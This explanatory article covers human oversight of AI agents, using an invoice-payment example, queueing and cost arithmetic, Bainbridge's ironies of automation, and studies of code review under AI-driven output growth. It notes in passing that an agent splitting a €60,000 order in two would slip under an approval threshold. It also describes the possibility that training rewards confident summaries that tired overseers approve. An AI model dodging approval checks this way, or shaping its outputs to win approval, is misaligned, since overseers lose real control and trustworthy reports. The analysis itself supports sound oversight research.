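# Keeping humans in the loop of AI agent workflows: bottlenecks, error detection and the erosion of expertise

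## What a human in the loop does in an agent workflow

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems, with little instruction along the way. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent takes a goal, such as paying a company's suppliers, works out the steps and performs them in the company's own software. Firms that use agents usually keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves what the agent is about to do, checks what it has done, or finishes the job when it fails. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out. How much protection the person provides depends on how many cases they can check, how many errors they catch, and whether they still know the work well enough to judge it.

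There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of products, requires more. An agent must work from a high-level goal and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own (a tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a database query). IMDA's distinction between what an agent can access and change and how freely it decides is more useful for thinking about oversight. An agent that follows a rigid script but can release payments can do far more damage to the accounts than one with wide discretion but read-only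 access.

### One invoice, from inbox to payment

An agent in the accounts department of a large company might open the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, extract the supplier, amounts and due date from each PDF, and find the supplier in the company's records. It then compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy) and the goods receipt (what arrived), a check that accountants call a three-way match. If the three agree, it schedules the payment.

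Commercial products already do part of this. Microsoft's Payables Agent reads emailed invoices, identifies the vendor, suggests an account for each line and produces a draft. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it never posts an invoice without human approval. It can create a record for an unknown supplier, but the record stays blocked until a person releases it. The reason, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, is that companies usually approve a new vendor and its bank details by phoning the vendor's finance department. The overview lists purchase-order matching as a future feature, so the agent in the example does more than the preview version did.

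A person can enter the process at six points. The first comes before the agent runs, when someone sets its limits: which records it may change, the largest payment it may schedule, and which cases it must hand over. The second comes when the agent proposes a plan. For an unusual job, such as clearing a backlog of disputed invoices, a person can read and edit the proposed steps before the agent starts. The plan for the daily run is the same every morning, so there is little in it to approve.

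While working, an agent can pause and request permission for a particular action through an approval prompt. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and for cases users define themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount. After the agent prepares a payment, a person can check it against the supporting documents before any money leaves. An auditor can also review last month's payments in time to correct next month's limits.

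Sixth, a person takes over after a failure, when it can be unclear what the agent has done. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) through twenty-four invented everyday, office and technical tasks. In twelve of the tasks the agent had to change something in a system, and the researchers made its first attempt return an unclear status. In 235 of the 310 runs where this happened, the agent managed neither to check whether the operation had gone through nor to retry it. When the operation had not taken effect, agents completed 14 of 180 runs, against 70 of 180 when the replies were clear. Some of these models were weak (three completed no task at all under ordinary conditions), so the rates are weak evidence about the best agents. But a person who takes over can face the same uncertainty. If the operation was a payment,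 somebody has to find out whether the supplier got the money before anyone sends it again.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve an action or result before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An agent assigned to pay suppliers would make no payments in the first case and all of them in the second.

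Small design choices determine whether a human is in the loop or on it. A manager is in the loop if the day's payments wait for the manager to release them at five o'clock, and on the loop if they go out at five unless the manager objects. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows on the automation platform n8n, describes an approval step with three outcomes: approved, rejected and timed out. If a payment goes ahead after its request times out, the manager is on the loop, even though the workflow has an approval step.

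Baum and Laux define the terms by cause and effect, so a clerk whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even after clicking "approve" a thousand times without reading. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of repeated work with increasingly autonomous agents, makes the same distinction between involvement and oversight, since a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement.

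This makes counts of human involvement hard to interpret. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a looser criterion than a gate. Claude classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering. The n8n study found that most n8n workflows connect the AI's output to an action with no explicit human step.

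The Anthropic data also show that as people gain experience, they shift from approving actions in advance to interrupting the agent while it works. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%, and they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Some of this shift may be unavoidable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer chains of them, and that approvals should be required at points chosen according to risk and reversibility.

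### Stopping, finding and taking over

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help train the system. In a business process, these expectations amount to three jobs, and a person equipped for one may be useless at another.

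| Job | Time | Information | Authority | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a bad action | Before the payment leaves | What the agent is about to do, and whether anyone can undo it | To refuse, even with a supplier pressing for payment | Recognising an unacceptable action |
| Find an error | Some minutes for every invoice, right or wrong | The source documents, the current rules, the steps the agent took | To open the records and send work back | Knowing what the correct result would be |
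| Take over | Hours, at short notice | The state of the half-finished job: what has gone out and what has not | To do everything the agent could do | Doing the whole task unaided |

Companies most easily overlook the information column. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures to their causes, shows why with a worked example in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The vendor is approved and low-risk, the purchase order shows the same amount, and the three-way match succeeds. But company policy now requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000, and the agent's written procedure still has the old threshold of $50,000. The vendor record also has a flag for procurement review, but checking it isn't part of the procedure. A reviewer who knows the current policy can reject the invoice in a few seconds, but one who sees only the invoice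 and the match will approve it.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They say an overseer needs knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and the chance to intervene. The builders of the agents they observed had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button serves the first job in the table, but it helps with the second only if the person can already tell that something is wrong.

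### Counting the errors that escape

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a day, the agent gets 2% of them wrong, and a person needs 4 minutes to review one. These are round figures for illustration. The agent then makes 20 errors a day, and reviewing everything takes 4,000 minutes, or nearly 67 hours of work. The share of the agent's errors that the reviewers catch is their detection rate. An error that passes the check and takes effect is an escaped error, and the number of them follows directly:

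escaped errors = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

A company with a detection rate of 80% pays 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4 wrong invoices a day, while one with a detection rate of 20% pays 16. Both companies spend the same 67 hours and have a person at the same point in the process.

The company also cannot easily tell which of the two it is, because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. If they catch four a day, they may have missed one or sixteen. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but a very good agent would also produce a low rate.

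The identity has a less obvious consequence. Let the agent improve until it errs on only 0.5% of invoices, and let the reviewers relax until they catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. The number escaping is 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 4, exactly where it started. A fourfold gain in the agent's accuracy has bought the company nothing. (The formula also treats all errors as equal, which they are not: a payment to a fraudster's account costs more than stationery in the wrong budget.)

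### Bainbridge's ironies

The question of whether people relax as a machine improves predates AI agents. Engineers had already automated chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, and had kept people there to supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how that arrangement undermines itself. Bainbridge wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, yet designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

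Taking over requires skills that fade without regular practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant from one output level to another smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone called in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also usually involve something unusual, so handling them takes more skill than normal operation.

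She thought monitoring was close to impossible, although it looks easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The company also asks operators to judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, even though it installed the system because it does the job better than they do.

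She also observed that early automated plants relied on monitors who had been manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge's paper is a review and an argument, not an experiment, and it concerns processes that keep running while the operator thinks, whereas an invoice can wait. She concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and an accounts department has no equivalent of the operator's fine manual control. The half-hour limit comes from watching for rare signals, but an invoice reviewer gets a new document every four minutes and has to respond to it. The rarity of errors does carry over. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer meets a wrong invoice about every three hours and twenty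 minutes. The source of the skill also carries over, because people learn what a wrong invoice looks like largely by processing invoices.

In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues argued that today's AI agents recreate Bainbridge's problem, which they summarised as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them. The user approves them to keep the work moving, has less practice at looking for evidence and thinking problems through, and so loses the judgement that the approval was supposed to supply. In their account the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. They add that approvals can be fed back into training, a danger that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. If developers count approvals as successes, training can reward the confident summaries and oversimplified plans that a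 tired overseer approves, and these are even easier to approve. They describe this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it.

Their position paper draws on other people's studies and calls for developers and employers to design work around what overseers need. In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the paper's thesis, that supervising an agent simply wears people down, because experienced users interrupt agents more often than new users do. But a count of interruptions doesn't include the errors those users missed. Settling the matter would require detection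 rates for the same people before and after months of supervising an agent.

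## Why checking capacity limits output

In the invoice example, reviewing one day's work takes nearly 67 hours, which requires about ten people if each spends six and a half hours a day reviewing. Suppose the agent does well and the company gives it three times as many invoices. The company can buy the extra computing time the same day. But the review now takes 200 hours, or about 31 people, so the company has to hire more reviewers and teach them its purchasing rules.

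*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, expresses the limit that checking places on output as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V triples and C stays the same, a company that processes invoices can hold some back, hire more reviewers or let L shrink. Letting L shrink is easiest because nobody has to decide on it. Reviewers still sign every invoice but spend less time on each. For example, ten reviewers who each have 6 hours and 40 minutes to check a total of 3,000 invoices can spend an average of 80 seconds per invoice.

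Something similar has happened in patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more, and the resulting patents are less valid on average, according to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites. (A promotion may change other things about the job too, and these examiners were not checking the work of AI agents.)

### Waiting for a reviewer

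Having enough hours in total does not prevent delay, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, a single reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and some cases take longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A reviewer who needs 4 minutes per case has a service rate of 15 an hour.

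| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 14.5 | 97% | 120 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 14 cases an hour to 14.5 adds less than 4% to the work but doubles the delay. The reviewer can't save unused time from a quiet spell for the next rush, and near full load there are too few quiet spells to clear a backlog. So a company that wants quick decisions has to pay for some idle time. Several reviewers who share one queue have shorter delays than one reviewer at the same load, but their delays also rise sharply as they approach capacity.

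An extra hour is harmless for an invoice due in thirty days, but it matters more when an agent has stopped in the middle of a job. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that must wait for a manager's approval on any order of €50,000 or more. If no decision comes within ten minutes, the system refuses the order. By the formula above, a reviewer who clears 15 cases an hour could take only 9 of these requests an hour if decisions are to average ten minutes, including the wait. More than a third of the requests would still run out of time.

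Besanson insists on refusal because a system that approves unanswered requests has no check at all when its reviewers are busiest. But refusal has a price too, since good orders fail whenever the manager is busy. The company can also reduce the number of requests. If the agent takes the approval rules into account when it plans, it will propose fewer actions that need a person. Halving the requests from 14 an hour to 7 would cut the average decision time from an hour to seven and a half minutes. (An agent that splits a €60,000 order in two also sends fewer requests.)

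Errors that come back for repair make the queue longer still. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that either does tasks by hand or reviews AI drafts. In its example, a manual task takes an hour on average. A draft takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts contain an error that reviewers miss and that later takes the team well over two hours to repair. The average time per task with AI is therefore 0.85 hours, 15% less than by hand. Tasks can still wait longer to be started, because a few long repairs delay every task behind them. With one task arriving every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without.

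The extra nine minutes of waiting roughly equal the nine minutes saved on the task itself, so the total time hardly changes. Once the manual team is close to overload (above about 0.76 tasks an hour), AI shortens the wait as well. Bartolucci and Vivo also give a condition that is more useful in practice. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if the time for review plus the expected time for repairs is less than the time for doing the task by hand. The agent's drafting speed doesn't affect this condition. They warn that the condition can appear to hold when it doesn't, because customers or another department are doing the repairs.

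### The ceiling on speed-up

Suppose a report takes 8 hours to write and 2 to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.5, and the work goes 4 times faster. Even if the agent wrote the report instantly, the review would still take 2 hours, so the work could go at most 5 times faster. Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Once the writing takes half an hour, halving the review time would raise the gain from 4 times to 6.7, compared with 4.4 for halving the writing time again.

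Measured times show a similar limit. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with industry experts on professional tasks, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses its figures to calculate the speed-up when a person reviews every output. An expert needed 404 minutes for a task, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5. Grading took 109 minutes, which the calculation uses as a stand-in for review time. The speed-up is then at most 404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56 times, and a model that answered instantly would raise this limit only to about 3.7. The 100-fold speed-up in OpenAI's announcement counts only the model's time.

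The 3.56-fold speed-up applies only if the expert never has to repair a draft. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's own 39% of the time. If the expert redid the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases, the speed-up would be only 1.12-fold. Better models than GPT-5 should raise the 1.12, but the 3.56 depends on the 109-minute review time, not on the quality of the drafts. A manager deciding whether a report can go to a client may need more or less time than a grader. The calculation also assumes that review catches every error.

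This applies to work that a person reviews in full. If the company in the first example reviewed only one report in four, its average time per report would fall to an hour and the gain would rise to tenfold.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an item makes financial sense when

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the review

Take a review that costs $2 (4 minutes at $30 an hour), a reviewer who catches half of the errors, and a loss of $300 for each error that escapes. At an error rate of 2%, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $300 = $3 on average, so it pays. At 0.5% it saves 75 cents and the company is $1.25 worse off each time. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.3%. Poor checking has the same effect as a good agent: at 2% errors and a detection rate of 20%, the review saves $1.20 and no longer pays. (The rule ignores the cost of good invoices that the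 reviewer wrongly holds up.)

Review may save money on only some of a day's invoices. Suppose the agent makes five errors in 1,000 invoices, three of them among the 50 from new suppliers. Reviewing those 50 saves $9 per invoice, but reviewing all 1,000 loses money.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar threshold for a reviewer who can see some signs of risk in each draft. Their threshold accounts for the delay each review causes to everything else in the queue, so it rises when the team is busy. In one of their illustrations, risky drafts become more common, and the chance of error at which a draft gets any review rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewers in this model check less when there are more errors to find because each review delays more work, not because they are tired or careless.

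A company's records can miss the rare, expensive errors that make reviews worthwhile. Suppose one error in a thousand sends $1 million to a fraudster and the others cost $300 each. The average loss is then about $1,300, and at a 0.5% error rate a review saves $3.25 on average, which is more than it costs. But a company that makes five errors a day makes only 300 in sixty working days, and there is a 74% chance that none of them is the $1 million kind. Its records would then show an average loss of $300, and a manager who relied on them would end the reviews.

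An average detection rate can mislead in the same way. Fraudsters design their invoices to look right, so reviewers who catch half of the ordinary errors may catch none of the frauds, in which case the review is again worth 75 cents. The company has to do the calculation separately for each kind of error. Even that isn't enough for a loss that would bankrupt the company, because it wouldn't survive to collect the savings from other years that were supposed to offset the loss.

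The rule also counts only the losses that the company bears. If $200 of each $300 loss falls on its suppliers, a review at a 2% error rate saves the company $1 and costs it $2. The company will skip the review, even though it would prevent $3 in losses for the company and its suppliers combined.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task two costs. In the simplified version of their model these are

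cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency / expert's experience

Computing power here also stands for the accumulated knowledge that AI systems draw on. Feedback latency is the time it takes to learn whether a result is right. It ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count all of that time as a cost, even if the checking itself takes an hour, because whoever signs off is responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts' wages may rise faster than their experience saves time, making the best verifiers the most expensive per task.

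Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than the verification budget, the paper's term for the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check. These two conditions produce four zones. The table uses the paper's names for them, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
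|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching an invoice to a purchase order |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Recommending a supplier for a ten-year contract |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Winning the trust of a supplier's owner |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. If agents can do 70 tasks in 100 and people can verify 50, the gap is 20 points. They acknowledge that this can understate the danger, because people may be able to verify some tasks that agents can't do. If people can verify only 40 of the 70 tasks that agents can do, the other 30 are in the runaway risk zone. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, but nothing in the formula for verification changes. Catalini and colleagues also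 expect automation to remove the junior work in which people gain experience, which would make verification even more expensive.

Catalini and colleagues argue that when firms run out of people to check AI's work, they will usually deploy it unchecked rather than slow down. The firm gets the savings from automation immediately, while the harm may appear years later and fall largely on others, like the suppliers' $200 in the example above. In their model, a firm spends more on verification when it is more liable for failures, and that spending approaches zero as liability does. Competition makes the problem worse, because buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will choose whichever is cheaper. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini doubts that calls to restrict AI to assisting people can withstand this pressure.

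If this argument is right, a shortage of reviewers limits only the output that someone has actually checked. Total output can keep growing, and errors in the unchecked part cause losses later. A firm slows down only if it requires review or if someone makes it pay for the errors.

### How cheap checking could become

The model contains no measured costs. It assumes that doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but doesn't change the cost to verify, so its main prediction, a widening gap between the two, is as much an assumption as a finding. Catalini and colleagues discuss ways to bring verification costs down, such as tools that condense an agent's behaviour into a form an expert can understand, and tamper-proof records of which model and data produced a result. They also consider using AI to do the checking, but expect it to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. In their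 account, better verification mostly requires deliberate investment, whereas automation gets cheaper by itself. Yet the coding agents that multiply a firm's output can also write its tests and build its review tools. If these cut the cost of checking as quickly as the cost of doing the work falls, the gap need not widen.

When a unit test (a small program that tests one piece of code) replaces a person's reading, Catalini and colleagues count the check as part of doing the work, no longer as verification. Verification then means only the checks left after the easy ones have been automated, so it is bound to look laborious. The whole forecast depends on how much checking is left, which can't be determined from the model.

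In some fields, checking capacity may limit output very little. Catalini and colleagues themselves point to protein folding and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm that an answer is right without understanding how the AI found it. If a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step, and a person only has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Software has some of the same advantage. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it the exception, because programs can check its outputs and errors surface quickly. In law, they note, checking takes a qualified practitioner. Evidence that review is getting cheaper in software firms may therefore not apply to law firms.

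The accounts department is somewhere in between. Suppose automatic checks settle 900 of the 1,000 invoices and a person reviews the other 100. The review takes under 7 hours instead of 67, and the agent could handle ten times as many invoices before the company again needed its original ten reviewers. But this large one-off gain will be used up if output keeps growing and a tenth of invoices still need a person. *Flow-by-Flow* is pessimistic because tools, training and hiring all add capacity more slowly than AI can add output.

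Automatic checks also have to be correct. A program with an out-of-date threshold for procurement review would wrongly approve every invoice like the $45,000 one described earlier, so somebody has to update the program when the policy changes. That work grows with the number of policy changes, not the number of invoices, which is the best reason to think that checking capacity need not limit routine work. This reasoning applies much less to a firm that sells legal advice, where a check written for one client's case may be useless for the next.

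## What happened to review when AI multiplied the work

Some software companies have already tried to review several times as much work with a pool of reviewers that grew far more slowly. A programmer who wants to change shared code typically submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can comment on, send back or approve before it becomes part of the product. The system records who approved each request, when, and whether they commented, so researchers can see whether a company held work back, found more reviewers or spent less time on each request.

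### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company, which the paper doesn't name, shared its data but took no part in the analysis. It paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

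The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output slightly more than that, so new staff don't explain the rise. Splitting changes into smaller pull requests to meet the target doesn't seem to explain it either, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

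AI's contribution to the rise is less certain. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level at the amount of use typical in April 2026. The rest of the 2.09-fold rise came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once. Better models and AI review tools may have caused it, or the cause may be unrelated to AI. Two stricter versions of the comparison give smaller effects that are not clearly different from zero. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so part of the link between heavy use and high output may come from higher output leading to heavier use.

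### Twice the load for each reviewer

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of people reviewing code grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares turn every 100 pull requests from before the order into roughly 310:

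| What people did | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing on record | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The falling percentages suggest that reviewers were doing less, but they were commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. That is only slightly more than the growth in their numbers, and the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. The company's capacity for this kind of review just didn't grow with its output. Most of the overflow went into silent approvals, which nearly tripled, and into changes that no person reviewed, which rose ninefold. In terms of the inequality V × L ≤ C, V rose faster than C, so L had to fall, and for about a third of the changes it fell to zero. (A silent approval isn't necessarily a careless one, because a reviewer may read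 closely and find nothing to object to.)

AI reviewers filled much of the gap, examining about 19% of pull requests at the start of the period and about 84% by the end. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

Review had slowed down before the company adopted this workaround. At the slowest point in 2025, 90% of merged pull requests went from first draft to merge within about 66 hours, and that time fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, the equivalent time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through careful human review.

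AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The shortage of reviewers, which He and colleagues give as the cause, doesn't fully explain the difference, because it should delay both kinds of pull request. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so reviewers may have needed longer to understand code that their colleague hadn't written, or the colleague may have needed longer to answer questions about it. The comparison also depends on the company's labeling of AI-authored changes, and it may have labeled some kinds of change more often than others. The 73-hour figure is better evidence of a shortage.

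### What a flat revert rate can miss

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly, though it should have risen if thinner review had let more bad code through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-authored changes. Within a week of merging one, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 percentage points more likely to submit a new feature there, which suggests a busy developer more than a faulty change.

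This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The share of changes with a written human comment almost halved, so reverts should have jumped if those comments had been the main thing keeping broken code out of the product.

A defect ends in a revert, though, only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A bug that stops customers from logging in will probably meet all three conditions within hours, but a security hole that no attacker has found yet doesn't meet the first. Nobody reverts a change because it duplicates an existing function or will make next year's features harder to build. A patched defect is recorded as a bug fix, not a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes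 repaired old defects or new ones.

If the share of bad changes stays the same but the number of changes triples, customers encounter three times as many bad changes.

The flat rate has at least three possible explanations. AI reviewers may catch the errors that people used to catch. Human comments may never have prevented many reverts, because they were mostly about issues like readability. Or the damage may take longer to appear than the study lasted. To choose between these explanations, the company would need to know what share of errors its human and AI reviewers each catch, which the study did not measure.

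### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) questioned code reviewers at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the respondents asked, 62% said they had found it difficult to keep up with the code they were expected or wanted to review, and 18% disagreed. More than half (56%) said keeping up was harder than before their colleagues used AI to write code, while 22% said it was easier.

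Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This is partly what advocates of AI review hope for, with tools clearing up small mistakes and people spending their time on what the tools handle badly. But reviewers also have more of this higher-level work to do. Because AI can build a prototype so quickly, some teams no longer discuss a design before somebody codes it, and the reviewer is the first person to question it. One interviewee described finding code that the task didn't seem to need, asking the author whether it was intentional, and often learning that it wasn't. In the survey, 49% said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain a change, and 26% said less often.

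Reviewers also can no longer decide how closely to read a change by who submitted it. They used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely than a newcomer's, but now they can't tell how much of it the colleague has read. One interviewee said every pull request needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get. Each review should therefore take longer, just as the number of reviews goes up.

Many respondents said they don't find that time. Asked how often they now review less thoroughly than they want to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Similarly, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% less often. One interviewee said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". More than half of respondents found reviewing more mentally draining than before.

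Survey respondents reported some improvements. They encountered pull requests whose descriptions lacked necessary context less often (47% against 20%), and they saw the same mistakes repeated across pull requests less often. The interviewees tended to complain about both problems. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy review loads and old, irregular code may explain the difference, so the interviews are a better guide to the worst-affected reviewers than to typical ones. The survey may also be biased, since only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with the most trouble may have been the most eager to reply.

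At this company, 82% of respondents had already used AI to review code. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. A survey taken at one moment can't show how much worse off they would have been without it. But faster reviews alone won't clear a queue if the number of pull requests grows just as quickly.

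### The remedies they rate highest

Newman and colleagues also asked which measures had helped most. Among those involving AI review tools, respondents most favoured having authors run an AI review on their own work before asking a person to look at it. In a statistical model of the answers, this measure had a 29% chance of ranking first. Running several AI passes or agents on the same change had a 20% chance. Giving the AI reviewer the team's own rules had an 11% chance, as did giving it more of the relevant code or supporting information.

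Respondents ranked other changes to the organisation of review separately. A selection:

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Somebody writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
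| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks very large changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Developers get training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

The top two measures shift work from the reviewer to the author, which reduces the time each review takes. Respondents gave a lower rating to adding capacity by assigning more people or hours, even though almost a third had seen it tried. Some measures score low partly because few people have seen them used. For example, only 12% had seen training sessions, but 10% put them in their top two.

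Respondents also ranked ways of managing their own attention. Being selective about what to examine within a pull request, which means accepting that some of the code will go unread, tied for first with setting aside more time. Concentrating on a smaller part of the code ranked just behind.

These rankings record opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures saves time or catches more errors. Reviewers have a reason to like a rule that gives authors more work, although many reviewers also write code. The rule may still be worth having, because an author who has just worked on a problem can often explain in a minute a decision that a reviewer would take much longer to reconstruct. But an author who runs an AI reviewer on AI-written code and reads neither the code nor the review has not added a human check.

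### Projects that can turn work away

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, and the people who maintain the code are often volunteers. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed by AI agents alone, and 16% had some human participation.

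In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation in review was almost the same for the agents' work (30.1%) as for the people's (30.8%). This suggests that people were not neglecting AI's work in particular. Projects that attract agents' pull requests may have had light review all along. Duma and colleagues also count a silent approval as no review. If He and colleagues had done the same, they would have found no human review for about 61% of their company's pull requests even before the order to double output.

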